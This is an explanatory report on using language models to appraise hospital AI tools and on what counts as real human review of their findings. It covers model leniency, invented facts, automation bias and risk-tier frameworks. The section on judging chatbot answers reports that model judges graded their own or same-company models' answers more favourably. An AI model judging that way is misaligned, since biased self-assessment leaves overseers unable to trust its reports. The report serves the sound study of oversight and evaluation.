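Altammami and colleagues also report that the model tended to assume a guideline met a requirement when the relevant details were missing, particularly in domains such as stakeholder involvement. Its scores on RIGHT, a checklist of what a guideline should report, were about 25% higher than people's. The reviewers suspect that models respond to form more than substance. If the same happened with vendor files, a file with a heading for every requirement might get credit for testing that it does not describe.

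People may still want to use the software because it is much faster. Wang and colleagues state that an appraisal normally takes two to four trained assessors about an hour and a half each, or three to six hours of work per guideline. The model took less than three minutes. The comparison does not include the time a person would need to check the model's work or the consequences of an error.

#### Large errors behind a similar total

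A much larger study shows how a total score can look accurate when the domain scores behind it are not. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues (2026) had three models appraise 1,423 articles using an instrument with six domains and a maximum total of 18. Human reviewers had already scored the same articles, almost always in pairs who worked separately and then agreed on a score.

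All three models gave mean total scores within one point of the human mean of 11.79. GPT-5 was slightly stricter (11.65), while Claude Sonnet 4 (12.32) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.72) were more lenient. But the models scored the articles lower than people did for sampling and much higher for validity evidence, meaning evidence that a study's tests or questionnaires measure what they are meant to measure. These errors partly cancelled out when Aldalou and colleagues added up the domain scores.

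A hospital's software could show a similar pattern. If it was too strict about the number of patients in a vendor's study and too lenient about whether the study measured the right outcome, the overall score could still look reasonable. The committee might then ask the vendor to study more patients when it should have asked for a different test.

Gemini gave higher scores than people did mainly to weaker studies, and the difference shrank as the human scores rose. An average across all studies would understate this problem, because weak studies are the ones an appraisal most needs to catch. The researchers used a single, unrefined prompt and set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning effort, so other prompts or settings might give better results.

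#### An older comparison

Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, used a customised version of GPT-4 from February 2024 to assess 36 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in a trial's design or conduct that could distort its result. The model rated five trials as high risk, compared with nine for the researchers. The model's ratings matched the researchers' on 17 of the 36 trials, hardly more than chance would produce. With so few trials, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

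Di Pumpo and colleagues also asked the model to rate how far each project had involved the local community, on a five-level scale. The model put 33 of the 36 projects at the same level, while the researchers had put nine there. If software sorted AI tools into risk tiers this way, almost all of them would land in one tier, making the tiers of little use. The team ran each prompt twice and got the same judgements, so consistency was not a sign of accuracy.

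### Grading answers when information is missing

Leniency also matters when one language model judges the output of another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether such a judge notices when a chatbot has answered too confidently. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations for evaluating chatbots, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, so that the chatbot might lack details it needed. A good response would acknowledge the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty, rather than give a definite answer as though nothing were missing.

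Four models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each answered all 50 messages. The models then graded all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, graded a sample of 50 answers without knowing which model had written each one or how the models had graded it.

The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers. The stricter one accepted 52% and the more lenient one accepted 70%. The model judges accepted 66% (Grok), 72% (Gemini), 80% (Claude) and 84% (GPT-5.5). All four were significantly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the lenient one. How permissive the models appear therefore depends partly on which clinician a hospital would treat as the standard.

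Using several models as judges did not solve the problem. All four approved 31 of the answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. The models may share a weakness, so four matching verdicts may be weaker confirmation than a committee might assume. Afrasyab found better agreement with the stricter clinician when an answer needed approval from all four models than when it needed only two. The sample is too small to show that requiring all four approvals would work elsewhere.

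The chatbots' ranking also depended on which model judged them. When GPT-5.5 graded its own answers, it classed 14% as overconfident, which made it look like the second-safest of the four. The other three judges classed an average of 30% of its answers as overconfident. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was generally a lenient judge. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab still found that judges tended to favour models from their own company, although the evidence for GPT-5.5 alone was inconclusive. A hospital should find out which model a vendor's tool runs on before choosing a judge.

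Automatically deleting half a message produced some strange test cases. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 24 broke off in the middle of a word and seven did not involve a clinical decision. Afrasyab therefore looked separately at 28 answers to clinical questions where important information really was missing. The judges accepted about 79% of these and the stricter clinician only 46%, so the strange cases do not explain the judges' leniency. However, Afrasyab made this selection alone and declares a conflict of interest.

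These judges graded chatbot answers, not risk documents, so the result applies most directly to a hospital that uses a model to evaluate a patient-facing chatbot. A permissive judge would make that chatbot look safer than a strict clinician would. The result is weaker evidence about software that reads a vendor's file, though in both cases the software has to detect that something is missing.

### Four kinds of error

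The automated assessments in these studies made four kinds of error: they missed hazards, invented facts, gave wrong scores and treated missing information as compliance. These errors are worth separating because a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

**Missed hazards** are the least understood, because none of the comparisons measured what share of the real hazards a model would miss. People miss hazards too, as Shebl and colleagues found, so a fair test would compare the software's omissions with a human team's, using the same tool and the same set of known hazards.

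**Invented facts** include test results that do not exist and citations to the wrong part of a document, such as those in Sarchosoglou and colleagues' radiotherapy chatbot. Comparing scores does not reveal these errors. Pinto and colleagues and Aldalou and colleagues both asked their models to justify each score, but compared only the scores with those people gave. A model could give the same score as an expert for a false reason. If the committee passed that reason on to the people who run the tool, they might rely on a safeguard that does not exist.

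Wrong scores have received the most attention. Scores can be confusing because a high number means danger on some scales and quality on others. The table shows how each difference would affect a reader's impression.

| Study | Models | Model result against human result | Impression compared with the human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B, oss-120B | Mean RPN of 110 against 36 | Riskier |
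| Pinto and colleagues | ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean risk of 1.94 against 3.60 | Safer |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Quality 12.5% higher on average | Better, with wide variation |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Quality 22 to 60 points higher by domain | Better |
| Aldalou and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Quality of 11.65, 12.32 and 12.72 against 11.79 | Slightly worse for GPT-5, better for the others |
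| Di Pumpo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 trials at high risk of bias against 9 | Better, but not significantly |
| Afrasyab | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% to 84% of answers accepted against 52% and 70% | Safer than the stricter clinician's rating |

When automated and human ratings differed, the automated ones were usually more favourable to the document or product. The main exception is the MD Anderson study, which is also the only one where the models scored hazards they had proposed themselves. That may be a coincidence, since the studies differ in many other ways.

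The models range from a 2024 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer ones may have different error rates. The more recent models in Afrasyab's study were still lenient, but none of these studies gave the same task to successive versions of a model, so we cannot tell from them whether the problem is shrinking. A hospital also cannot assume that a figure for a named model applies to a product built on it, because the vendor's prompts and the documents it supplies may change the result.

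**Silence read as compliance** happens when a document has no information on whether it meets a requirement and the software treats the requirement as met. The AGREE II results are the clearest example. This error can be harder to spot than an invented fact because the software may only record a pass, without making a false statement that a reviewer could look up. It also differs from a missed hazard because the topic is on the list and appears to have been dealt with.

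Suppose a hospital's checklist asks whether the vendor of an AI scribe tested it with patients who use an interpreter, and the vendor's file does not mention interpreters. The correct entry is "not stated", and the next step is to ask the vendor. Software that can only record "yes" or "no" cannot report this. It would help to add "not stated" as a third option and to require a supporting passage for every "yes". Reviewers could then see at once which "yes" entries had no evidence, although they would still need to read the passages for the rest.

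## What counts as human review

A person reviews an automated risk finding when they check it against evidence, have a real chance of noticing errors, and can get the finding changed. A signature shows only that someone approved the finding. Hospitals need to distinguish review from approval, because reviewers may approve whatever the software produces even when a policy requires human review.

### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

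Human oversight of software takes three main forms. A person in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the software as it acts and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the rules the software works under and checks totals, without looking at every output.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines the first two forms in much the same way. It recommends a human in the loop for medium-risk and high-risk uses and a human on the loop for low-risk ones. Its nearest term for the third form is "human-in-command", in which people keep ultimate authority over the system. But its example of human-in-command, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, would fit the definition of a human in the loop equally well. Because the terms overlap in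 use, a hospital that promises "a human in the loop" should state what that person does with each finding.

Suppose a hospital uses software to assess an AI scribe, as in the visit-note example. A reviewer in the loop accepts, edits or rejects every finding before the committee sees it. With a reviewer on the loop, the software adds its findings directly to the assessment and alerts the reviewer in certain cases, such as when a severity score is very high. A reviewer over the loop decides which kinds of finding the software may file by itself, and every few months checks how many tools the software rated low risk and how often people rejected its findings.

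Each arrangement lets different errors through. A reviewer in the loop can correct a false claim before the committee relies on it, but may not notice the software making the same mistake in every file. Someone who checks totals could see that pattern, but the committee may already have decided on several tools by then. A reviewer on the loop depends on alerts, and a hazard the software never listed will not trigger one.

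In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that effective oversight often needs several layers at once. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs. Systemic oversight examines results over a longer period and leads to changes in the software or how people use it, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. This is a conceptual framework from researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, and they did not test it in a hospital.

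### Review and sign-off

A reviewer in any of these positions may still do no more than sign off on assessments. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

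Gaube and colleagues warn that without those conditions, an organisation may create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a related concern about a "moral crumple zone", where the person in the loop is blamed for a failure that began inside an opaque system.

Signing off on a claim without checking it can also do more damage than recording that nobody has checked it. A committee member may ask about a claim marked as unchecked, but the same claim looks settled when a clinician's name is beside it.

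### The argument for human review, and Ben Green's critique

The usual argument for human review is that software makes mistakes, but a reviewer will catch the serious ones before a committee relies on them. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong finding, has the evidence and time to check it, is willing to disagree with it, and can change the result. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of wrong findings, independently of the others, reviewers would correct about 41% of those findings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

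Ben Green makes the best-known sceptical argument, against policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In 2022 passages quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, he argues that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", so these policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. Green suggests relying mainly on institutional oversight instead of individual human overseers.

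Hospitals could make the same mistake with risk assessment software. A hospital might buy an untested product and answer every doubt about it by saying that a clinician reads the findings. The strength of that answer depends on how well people catch errors, which researchers have studied mostly in diagnosis.

### Recognising a wrong finding

The main threat to the first premise is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of software security, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the software did not flag.

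#### A randomised trial with planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

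Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some wrong advice.

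These averages probably understate how much reading a wrong recommendation affects a physician. Half the advice in the second group was correct, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

However, the trial had no group without AI. The control group received good advice on all six cases, so part of the difference may come from help the other group missed rather than harm from the errors. In an experiment with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

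#### Experience helps, but only partly

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and saw a suggested category for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

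When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The high rate of wrong suggestions and the opening run of correct ones make the study a severe test, so its figures do not predict how often radiologists would accept wrong suggestions from a real product.

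A smaller experiment comes closer to automated risk scoring. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how a language model's risk estimates affected the decisions of 20 radiology residents judging written breast-imaging cases. Training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was too small to estimate the size of that effect with any confidence.

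A hospital should not assume that general training in AI has the same effect as experience in the field. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still did worse when the advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

#### Evidence that reviewers can resist

Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 observations with AI, 477 (9.1%) changed from a wrong to a correct diagnosis, and only 32 (0.6%) lost accuracy.

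The 0.6% looks reassuring partly because the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In 12 cases, a pathologist did worse by strictly adopting a wrong prediction. If all 12 are among those 120, this happened with about one in ten wrong predictions. That is still far better than the mammogram result, and it suggests that specialists can reject many errors in a task they know well.

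*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares physicians' notes from real consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and reports no detectable sign that physicians adopted its text directly. This counts against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the physicians would have caught a mistake.

The first premise therefore holds some of the time, and how often depends on the reviewer's experience and the task. None of these tasks involved reviewing a risk assessment.

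### How checking a document differs from diagnosing a patient

In the diagnostic experiments, the physician had the case in front of them and could reach an answer without the AI. A person reviewing a risk finding starts with a statement about a vendor's file and may not have read the file itself. The assessment may also contain dozens of statements, some of which, such as occurrence scores, have no agreed correct answer.

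A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues is closer to this work. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. A summary by epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. The physicians checked a few sentences at a time, with the draft and the patient's message side by side, whereas committee members review longer documents about less familiar products.

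Missing information makes document review even harder. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines legal drafting with AI, notes that a lawyer can check a false citation against the record, but nothing in a draft points to a relevant case it omits. The paper concludes that the lawyer can find the missing case only by redoing the research.

The legal argument goes a little too far for risk assessments, since past incidents and lists of known failures can reveal some gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. That finding may not apply to a committee, because a doctor answering a patient's question already has a good idea of what the reply should contain. The legal argument still applies to an unfamiliar tool, because its reviewers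 may not know what to look for.

### Having the evidence and the time

A reviewer needs the source behind each claim, in a form they can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* reports a similar pattern for explanations, which can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a finding that cites page 14 of a security report, while a fluent paragraph about why the vendor seems trustworthy may only make the finding more persuasive.

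Human review also depends on reviewers having enough time. For illustration, if an assessment contained 60 findings and each took five minutes to check, the review would take five hours. A hospital that added 12 tools a month would need 60 hours of review a month, not counting committee discussion. Hospitals that buy software to save time will be tempted to leave this work out when they calculate the time saved.

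Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that editing the AI's replies may take physicians longer than writing their own. In a separate randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

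Giving people more time and evidence would not be enough unless they used the time to check. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could use conventional resources, yet the errors still lowered their scores.

### Being willing to disagree

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured when physicians stick to their own judgement. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own.

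Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected nearly five wrong answers for every correct answer they changed to a wrong one. But when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support CORA, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A passage on the right disease or drug could look like proof without establishing the answer.

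The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. The questions with convincing passages may have been harder. Every physician answered alone first, so some changes may have come from thinking about the question twice rather than from CORA.

Reviewers can also reject the AI's assessments too often. When physicians in this study were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer only 64.3% of the time. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people often stop using automation because of false alarms. A committee reviewer who has rejected twenty trivial warnings may also dismiss a serious one.

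Hospital politics could make disagreement harder than it was in any of these experiments. The physicians answered on their own and faced no consequences for changing an answer. A reviewer who rejects a low-risk rating may delay a project that a senior executive supports. The executive can cite the automated score, while the reviewer may have only a hunch and a question the vendor hasn't answered.

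### Being able to change the result

The experiments provide almost no evidence on the fourth premise because participants controlled their own final answers. Chanda and colleagues, for example, let every physician keep or change their answer. In a hospital, a reviewer's correct judgment may have no effect because someone else writes the final document, or because the software keeps an old summary after the reviewer has corrected a finding.

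Gaube and colleagues treat control as a condition of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly argue that overseers need sufficient authority, including the independence to question and challenge the AI's output. Both positions are persuasive, since reviewers cannot prevent harm if their objections cannot change anything. But the arguments are conceptual and do not show how often hospital reviewers have this power.

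### Later answers to the sceptical argument

The experiments support Green's concern that a human reviewer is a weak guarantee, but they do not show that people are unable to oversee software at all. The pathologists rejected most wrong predictions, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually resisted wrong advice when the passages looked weak.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and treat this as a design problem. They distinguish three aims: handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails; error detection, in which a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it; and synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. Review can be worthwhile for a hospital without synergy, which seems hard to achieve. In Chanda and colleagues' study, assisted physicians did no better than CORA alone,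 and *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did not find collaboration automatically superior to AI alone.

A second answer is to depend less on the reviewer. Danielle Bitterman, a radiation oncologist, told an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration that hospitals "cannot rely only on human oversight". Her slides for that talk, *Safety from the Systems to Patient Levels* (Bitterman, 2024), also list simulation before clinical use, usability testing, regular quality checks and audits of flagged outputs. Giving this answer means conceding much of Green's argument, since institutions would have to carry out most of those measures.

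Some experimental evidence also suggests that better design helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers derived these case ratings from three language models of different families.

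The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the true effect could be quite small. The trial tested the two kinds of warning together, so it cannot show which one worked. Such warnings also depend on other models detecting the error, and Afrasyab's results suggest that those models will sometimes miss it. A green light on a wrong finding could then make a reviewer less careful.

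Green's argument is therefore strongest against policies that require a reviewer but never check whether the reviewer catches errors. It is weaker against a hospital that designs the reviewer's work carefully, measures the results with planted errors, and has other safeguards for errors the reviewer misses.

### Design measures for the individual reviewer

Five measures address different weaknesses in the reviewer's task. Researchers have tested some of them in related work, though not with a hospital governance committee.

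#### Independent first ratings

An independent first rating is a reviewer's own judgement, recorded before they see the automated rating. It is meant to stop the automated rating from influencing the reviewer's. To rate a hazard, the reviewer would read the vendor's evidence, write down scores for severity, occurrence and detectability, and only then open the automated scores. Any large difference would need an explanation.

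*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second, so its benefits do not seem to depend on showing its answer first.

Reviewers who decide first can still be misled. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study decided first, and many still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Recording a first rating does let someone see later that the reviewer changed it. But it takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for findings that could change a tool's risk tier.

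#### Links to source passages

Links are meant to fix the lack of evidence by letting the reviewer open the passage behind a claim without searching a long file. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found at least one supportive passage, and on 65.8% when they found none. A supportive passage was therefore a sign that an answer was right, but the passages also made some wrong answers more convincing, so links need to be used with care.

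A link helps most when the reviewer has to answer a specific question about the linked passage. In the visit-note example, a reviewer asked "Is there a relevant passage?" could point to the vendor's statement about equity and answer yes. Asking "Which results does the passage report?" would reveal the missing results. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its topic, and systems that require an explicit check before someone revises an answer.

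#### A required search for omissions

Reviewers tend to focus on what an assessment includes, so they should check for omissions in a separate step. A reviewer could list the hazards they expect for this kind of tool before reading the automated assessment, add types of failure from past incidents, and then check whether the assessment covers each one. Each of these checks has a definite answer, unlike the general question of whether anything is missing.

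Fox and colleagues, who work at an AI evaluation company, tested this approach on software. They removed known facts from clinical notes and asked language models to judge the notes against transcripts of the consultations. In the main comparison, none of the eight ordinary designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes. Results improved when a model first listed the transcript's facts and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones.

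That is progress, but the method still missed nearly two-thirds. It also started from a transcript that contained the missing facts, whereas a vendor's file may omit a hazard. A committee's list therefore has to come partly from people who know the clinical work. It is uncertain whether the method would help human reviewers as much.

Asking several AI systems to check for gaps is no substitute for human review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined reviews may also have contained many mistaken criticisms.

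#### Written reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

Many forms ask for a comment only when a reviewer rejects a finding, which makes agreement the quicker choice, especially at the end of a long list. Asking for a reason either way is meant to remove this difference in effort. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer checked.

The reviewer's reason has to refer to something outside the finding. Someone who read only the finding could write "Agree, hazard is plausible." "Agree, the validation report gives error rates for 400 Spanish-language visits" shows which evidence the reviewer used, and a colleague can check it. Reviewers may still paste in standard phrases or copy the software's explanation. None of the trials described here compared reviewers who had to give reasons for agreeing with those who didn't, so the case for this measure rests on reasoning rather than trial results.

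#### Protected time

Protected time means hours that a reviewer's manager sets aside for the review, so that the reviewer does not have to fit it around clinics and meetings. It is meant to address the simplest reason reviewers sign off without checking, which is lack of time. The trials above did not vary the time available, so they cannot show how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra hour. A hospital could start by timing a few thorough reviews and using the results to limit how many assessments each person receives.

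Extra time works best when combined with the other measures. Without the vendor file, a reviewer who has an hour can only reread the same statements. A list of expected hazards gives the reviewer specific hazards to check for in that time.

### Three hard cases

Approving a correct finding counts as review only if the reviewer would have rejected it had it been wrong. Two minutes may be enough to open the contract folder and confirm that a vendor has not signed a privacy contract. But a reviewer who takes two minutes to approve a finding that an AI scribe performs equally well for all patients has probably just read the sentence and found it plausible.

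A correct outcome does not show that a person reviewed the AI's assessment. In the lung pathology trial, the AI's displayed prediction was right in about 98% of observations, so a person who approved everything without looking would have seemed very reliable. Planted-error tests can show whether a reviewer is checking the AI's findings, but only over many findings.

In the second case, a careful reviewer spends an afternoon on an assessment but has no access to the vendor file. They can still notice an implausible score, a recommendation that does not fit the hazard, or a failure missing from the hazard list. They cannot tell whether the vendor's documents support the claims, so they have reviewed the reasoning and the hazard list but not the facts. The reviewer should mark those claims as unverified and ask for the file, because an unqualified signature would make the review look more complete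 than it was.

In the last case, an expert reads the file, finds real errors and objects every time, but nobody acts on the objections. Although the expert has done everything a reviewer can do alone, the hospital still does not have effective review, because its assessments would be the same without the expert.

Human review requires someone with authority to consider each objection an expert raises, answer it, and change the finding if the objection is correct. The committee may have good grounds to overrule an objection, such as evidence that the expert had not seen. If no objection has ever changed anything, the hospital should find out whether the expert was wrong every time before it calls the process human review.

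## How to divide the review among people

Careful review takes hours, and a hospital that adds a dozen AI tools a month may not have enough qualified people to review each one closely. It can save time by reviewing lower-risk tools less closely, but a tool wrongly rated low-risk may then never get a careful review. It can also split each assessment among specialists, though a hazard that falls between two specialties may have no reviewer.

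### How a risk tier sets the depth of review

A tool's risk tier can determine how many questions people ask about it, what evidence the vendor must supply and who reviews it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a coalition of health systems, AI developers and other groups, has drafted 57 yes-or-no statements for vendors to complete. According to CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups*, 16 of them apply to every vendor, and the tier determines which of the others apply. CHAI has not yet piloted the draft with vendors and health systems.

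Three published frameworks give rules for choosing the tier. They are meant for people assessing AI tools and don't cover how closely to check findings written by software, but a hospital could use the same tiers to decide that.

#### FAIR-AI

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that a large US health system developed for its own use. The business owner fills in an intake form with the tool's intended use, expected benefits, worst-case scenarios and supporting evidence. A data scientist then answers ten screening questions, such as whether the tool could cause more than minor harm, handles sensitive data or supports decisions about diagnosis or billing.

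A tool is low risk only if it passes all ten questions. Otherwise the data scientist and the business owner go through 16 more detailed questions, and a single high-risk answer makes the tool high risk. For example, a tool is high risk if nobody can show that it performs well in all key patient groups, and "uncertain" counts as "no". High-risk tools go to the governance committee, which can allow them under high-risk conditions, limit them to a pilot or research study, or reject them.

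Wells and colleagues chose not to add the answers up into a score. They argue that the data for a reliable calculation rarely exist and that a combined score can dilute one important risk, as the risk priority number also can. Since the health system adopted FAIR-AI, about half of the tools it reviewed have come out as low risk.

#### CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool

CHAI (2026) announced version 3 of its Risk Categorization Tool in September. A hospital rates an AI tool low, medium or high on a series of "risk modifiers", which are features of the tool or its use that affect how much harm it could do. The modifiers fall into two domains: life and patient safety, and technology and data.

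In *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers*, Heldenberg (2026) explains that each of the 19 modifiers is rated separately, with no overall score, and that even one high rating is a reason for a deeper review. In CHAI's worked example, a chatbot that schedules appointments gets mostly low ratings, partly because a person confirms each appointment. Heldenberg argues that several ratings would rise if the AI were interpreting a conversation about consent to surgery. He runs a company that sells AI medical interpreting, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals assess such tools.

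CHAI describes the result as an initial categorisation and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Two hospitals could therefore give a tool the same ratings but review it in different depth. CHAI plans to develop guidance on the fuller risk assessment.

#### AI-GUARD

The *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), from the Pan American Health Organization and the Inter-American Development Bank, covers health ministries as well as hospitals. The user answers seven multiple-choice questions, each scored from 1 to 4, and averages the scores into three readings: strategic value, risk exposure and preliminary readiness. Two moderate readings generally put the AI tool under review in Tier 2, and two high readings put it in Tier 3. A high score means that the AI tool needs more oversight, so a project with an undefined purpose scores 4 under "strategic value", which a hurried reader could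 easily mistake for a good result.

Features that put a tool in Tier 3 regardless of its averages include directly influencing diagnosis, affecting vulnerable groups and processing identifiable health data at scale. PAHO tells users to choose the higher tier when they are unsure, and tells institutions not to downgrade a tier manually.

The tier then sets the number of questions, the pass marks and how long the assessment stays valid, from 24 months in Tier 1 to 12 months in Tier 3. It can also change the outcome. In one of PAHO's worked examples, a hospital wants a tool that predicts which emergency patients will deteriorate. PAHO puts it in Tier 2, where it receives temporary conditional authorisation although nobody outside the project has validated it. In Tier 3, the lack of external validation would have forced a redesign, regardless of its other scores. PAHO lists triage assistance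 under Tier 2 and prioritisation models under Tier 3, and this tool does some of both, so two careful reviewers could disagree about its tier.

#### The same AI scribe under each framework

| | FAIR-AI | CHAI, version 3 | AI-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Intake form, 10 screening questions and, if needed, 16 detailed ones | Ratings on 19 modifiers | Seven scored questions and a list of Tier 3 features |
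| Tiers | Low, moderate or high | Low, medium or high for each modifier | Tier 1, 2 or 3 |
| What triggers closer review | One failed screening question | One high rating | Two moderate or high readings, any Tier 3 feature, or doubt between tiers |
| What follows at the top level | Governance committee decides | The hospital carries out its own fuller assessment | Stricter pass marks and a review team without the developers |

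The AI scribe from the visit-note example would probably be high risk under FAIR-AI because it records people, which counts as a high-risk answer in the detailed questions. AI-GUARD is harder to apply because PAHO gives transcription as an example of Tier 1, but a scribe used across a hospital also processes identifiable health data at scale, which is a Tier 3 feature. Its rule for doubtful cases would put the scribe in Tier 3. With CHAI's tool, a hospital might rate the scribe high for sensitive data and low for decision autonomy, if clinicians actually edit the drafts.

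A tool's tier therefore depends partly on the framework. There is also little evidence about how well any of these tiers predict harm. Wells and colleagues do not report how many of their low-risk tools later caused problems, and PAHO's worked examples are simulations.

### The case for full review and for selective review

In a full review, a person checks every automated finding in every assessment. In a selective review, people use a rule to choose which findings or assessments to check. For example, a hospital could check every finding for high-tier tools and only a few for low-tier ones.

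With full review, reviewers can catch errors in any tool's assessment, however the hospital has sorted its tools. They also learn which mistakes the software tends to make. A hospital that has just bought risk assessment software does not yet know which findings it can safely leave unchecked, so it has good reason to start with full review.

Review mostly takes staff time. Suppose a hospital assesses 400 tools a year, half of them low-tier, as in Wells and colleagues' health system. At five hours each (the earlier estimate for 60 findings), reviewing every assessment in full would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. The work would also need several kinds of expert, so one person could not do it all.

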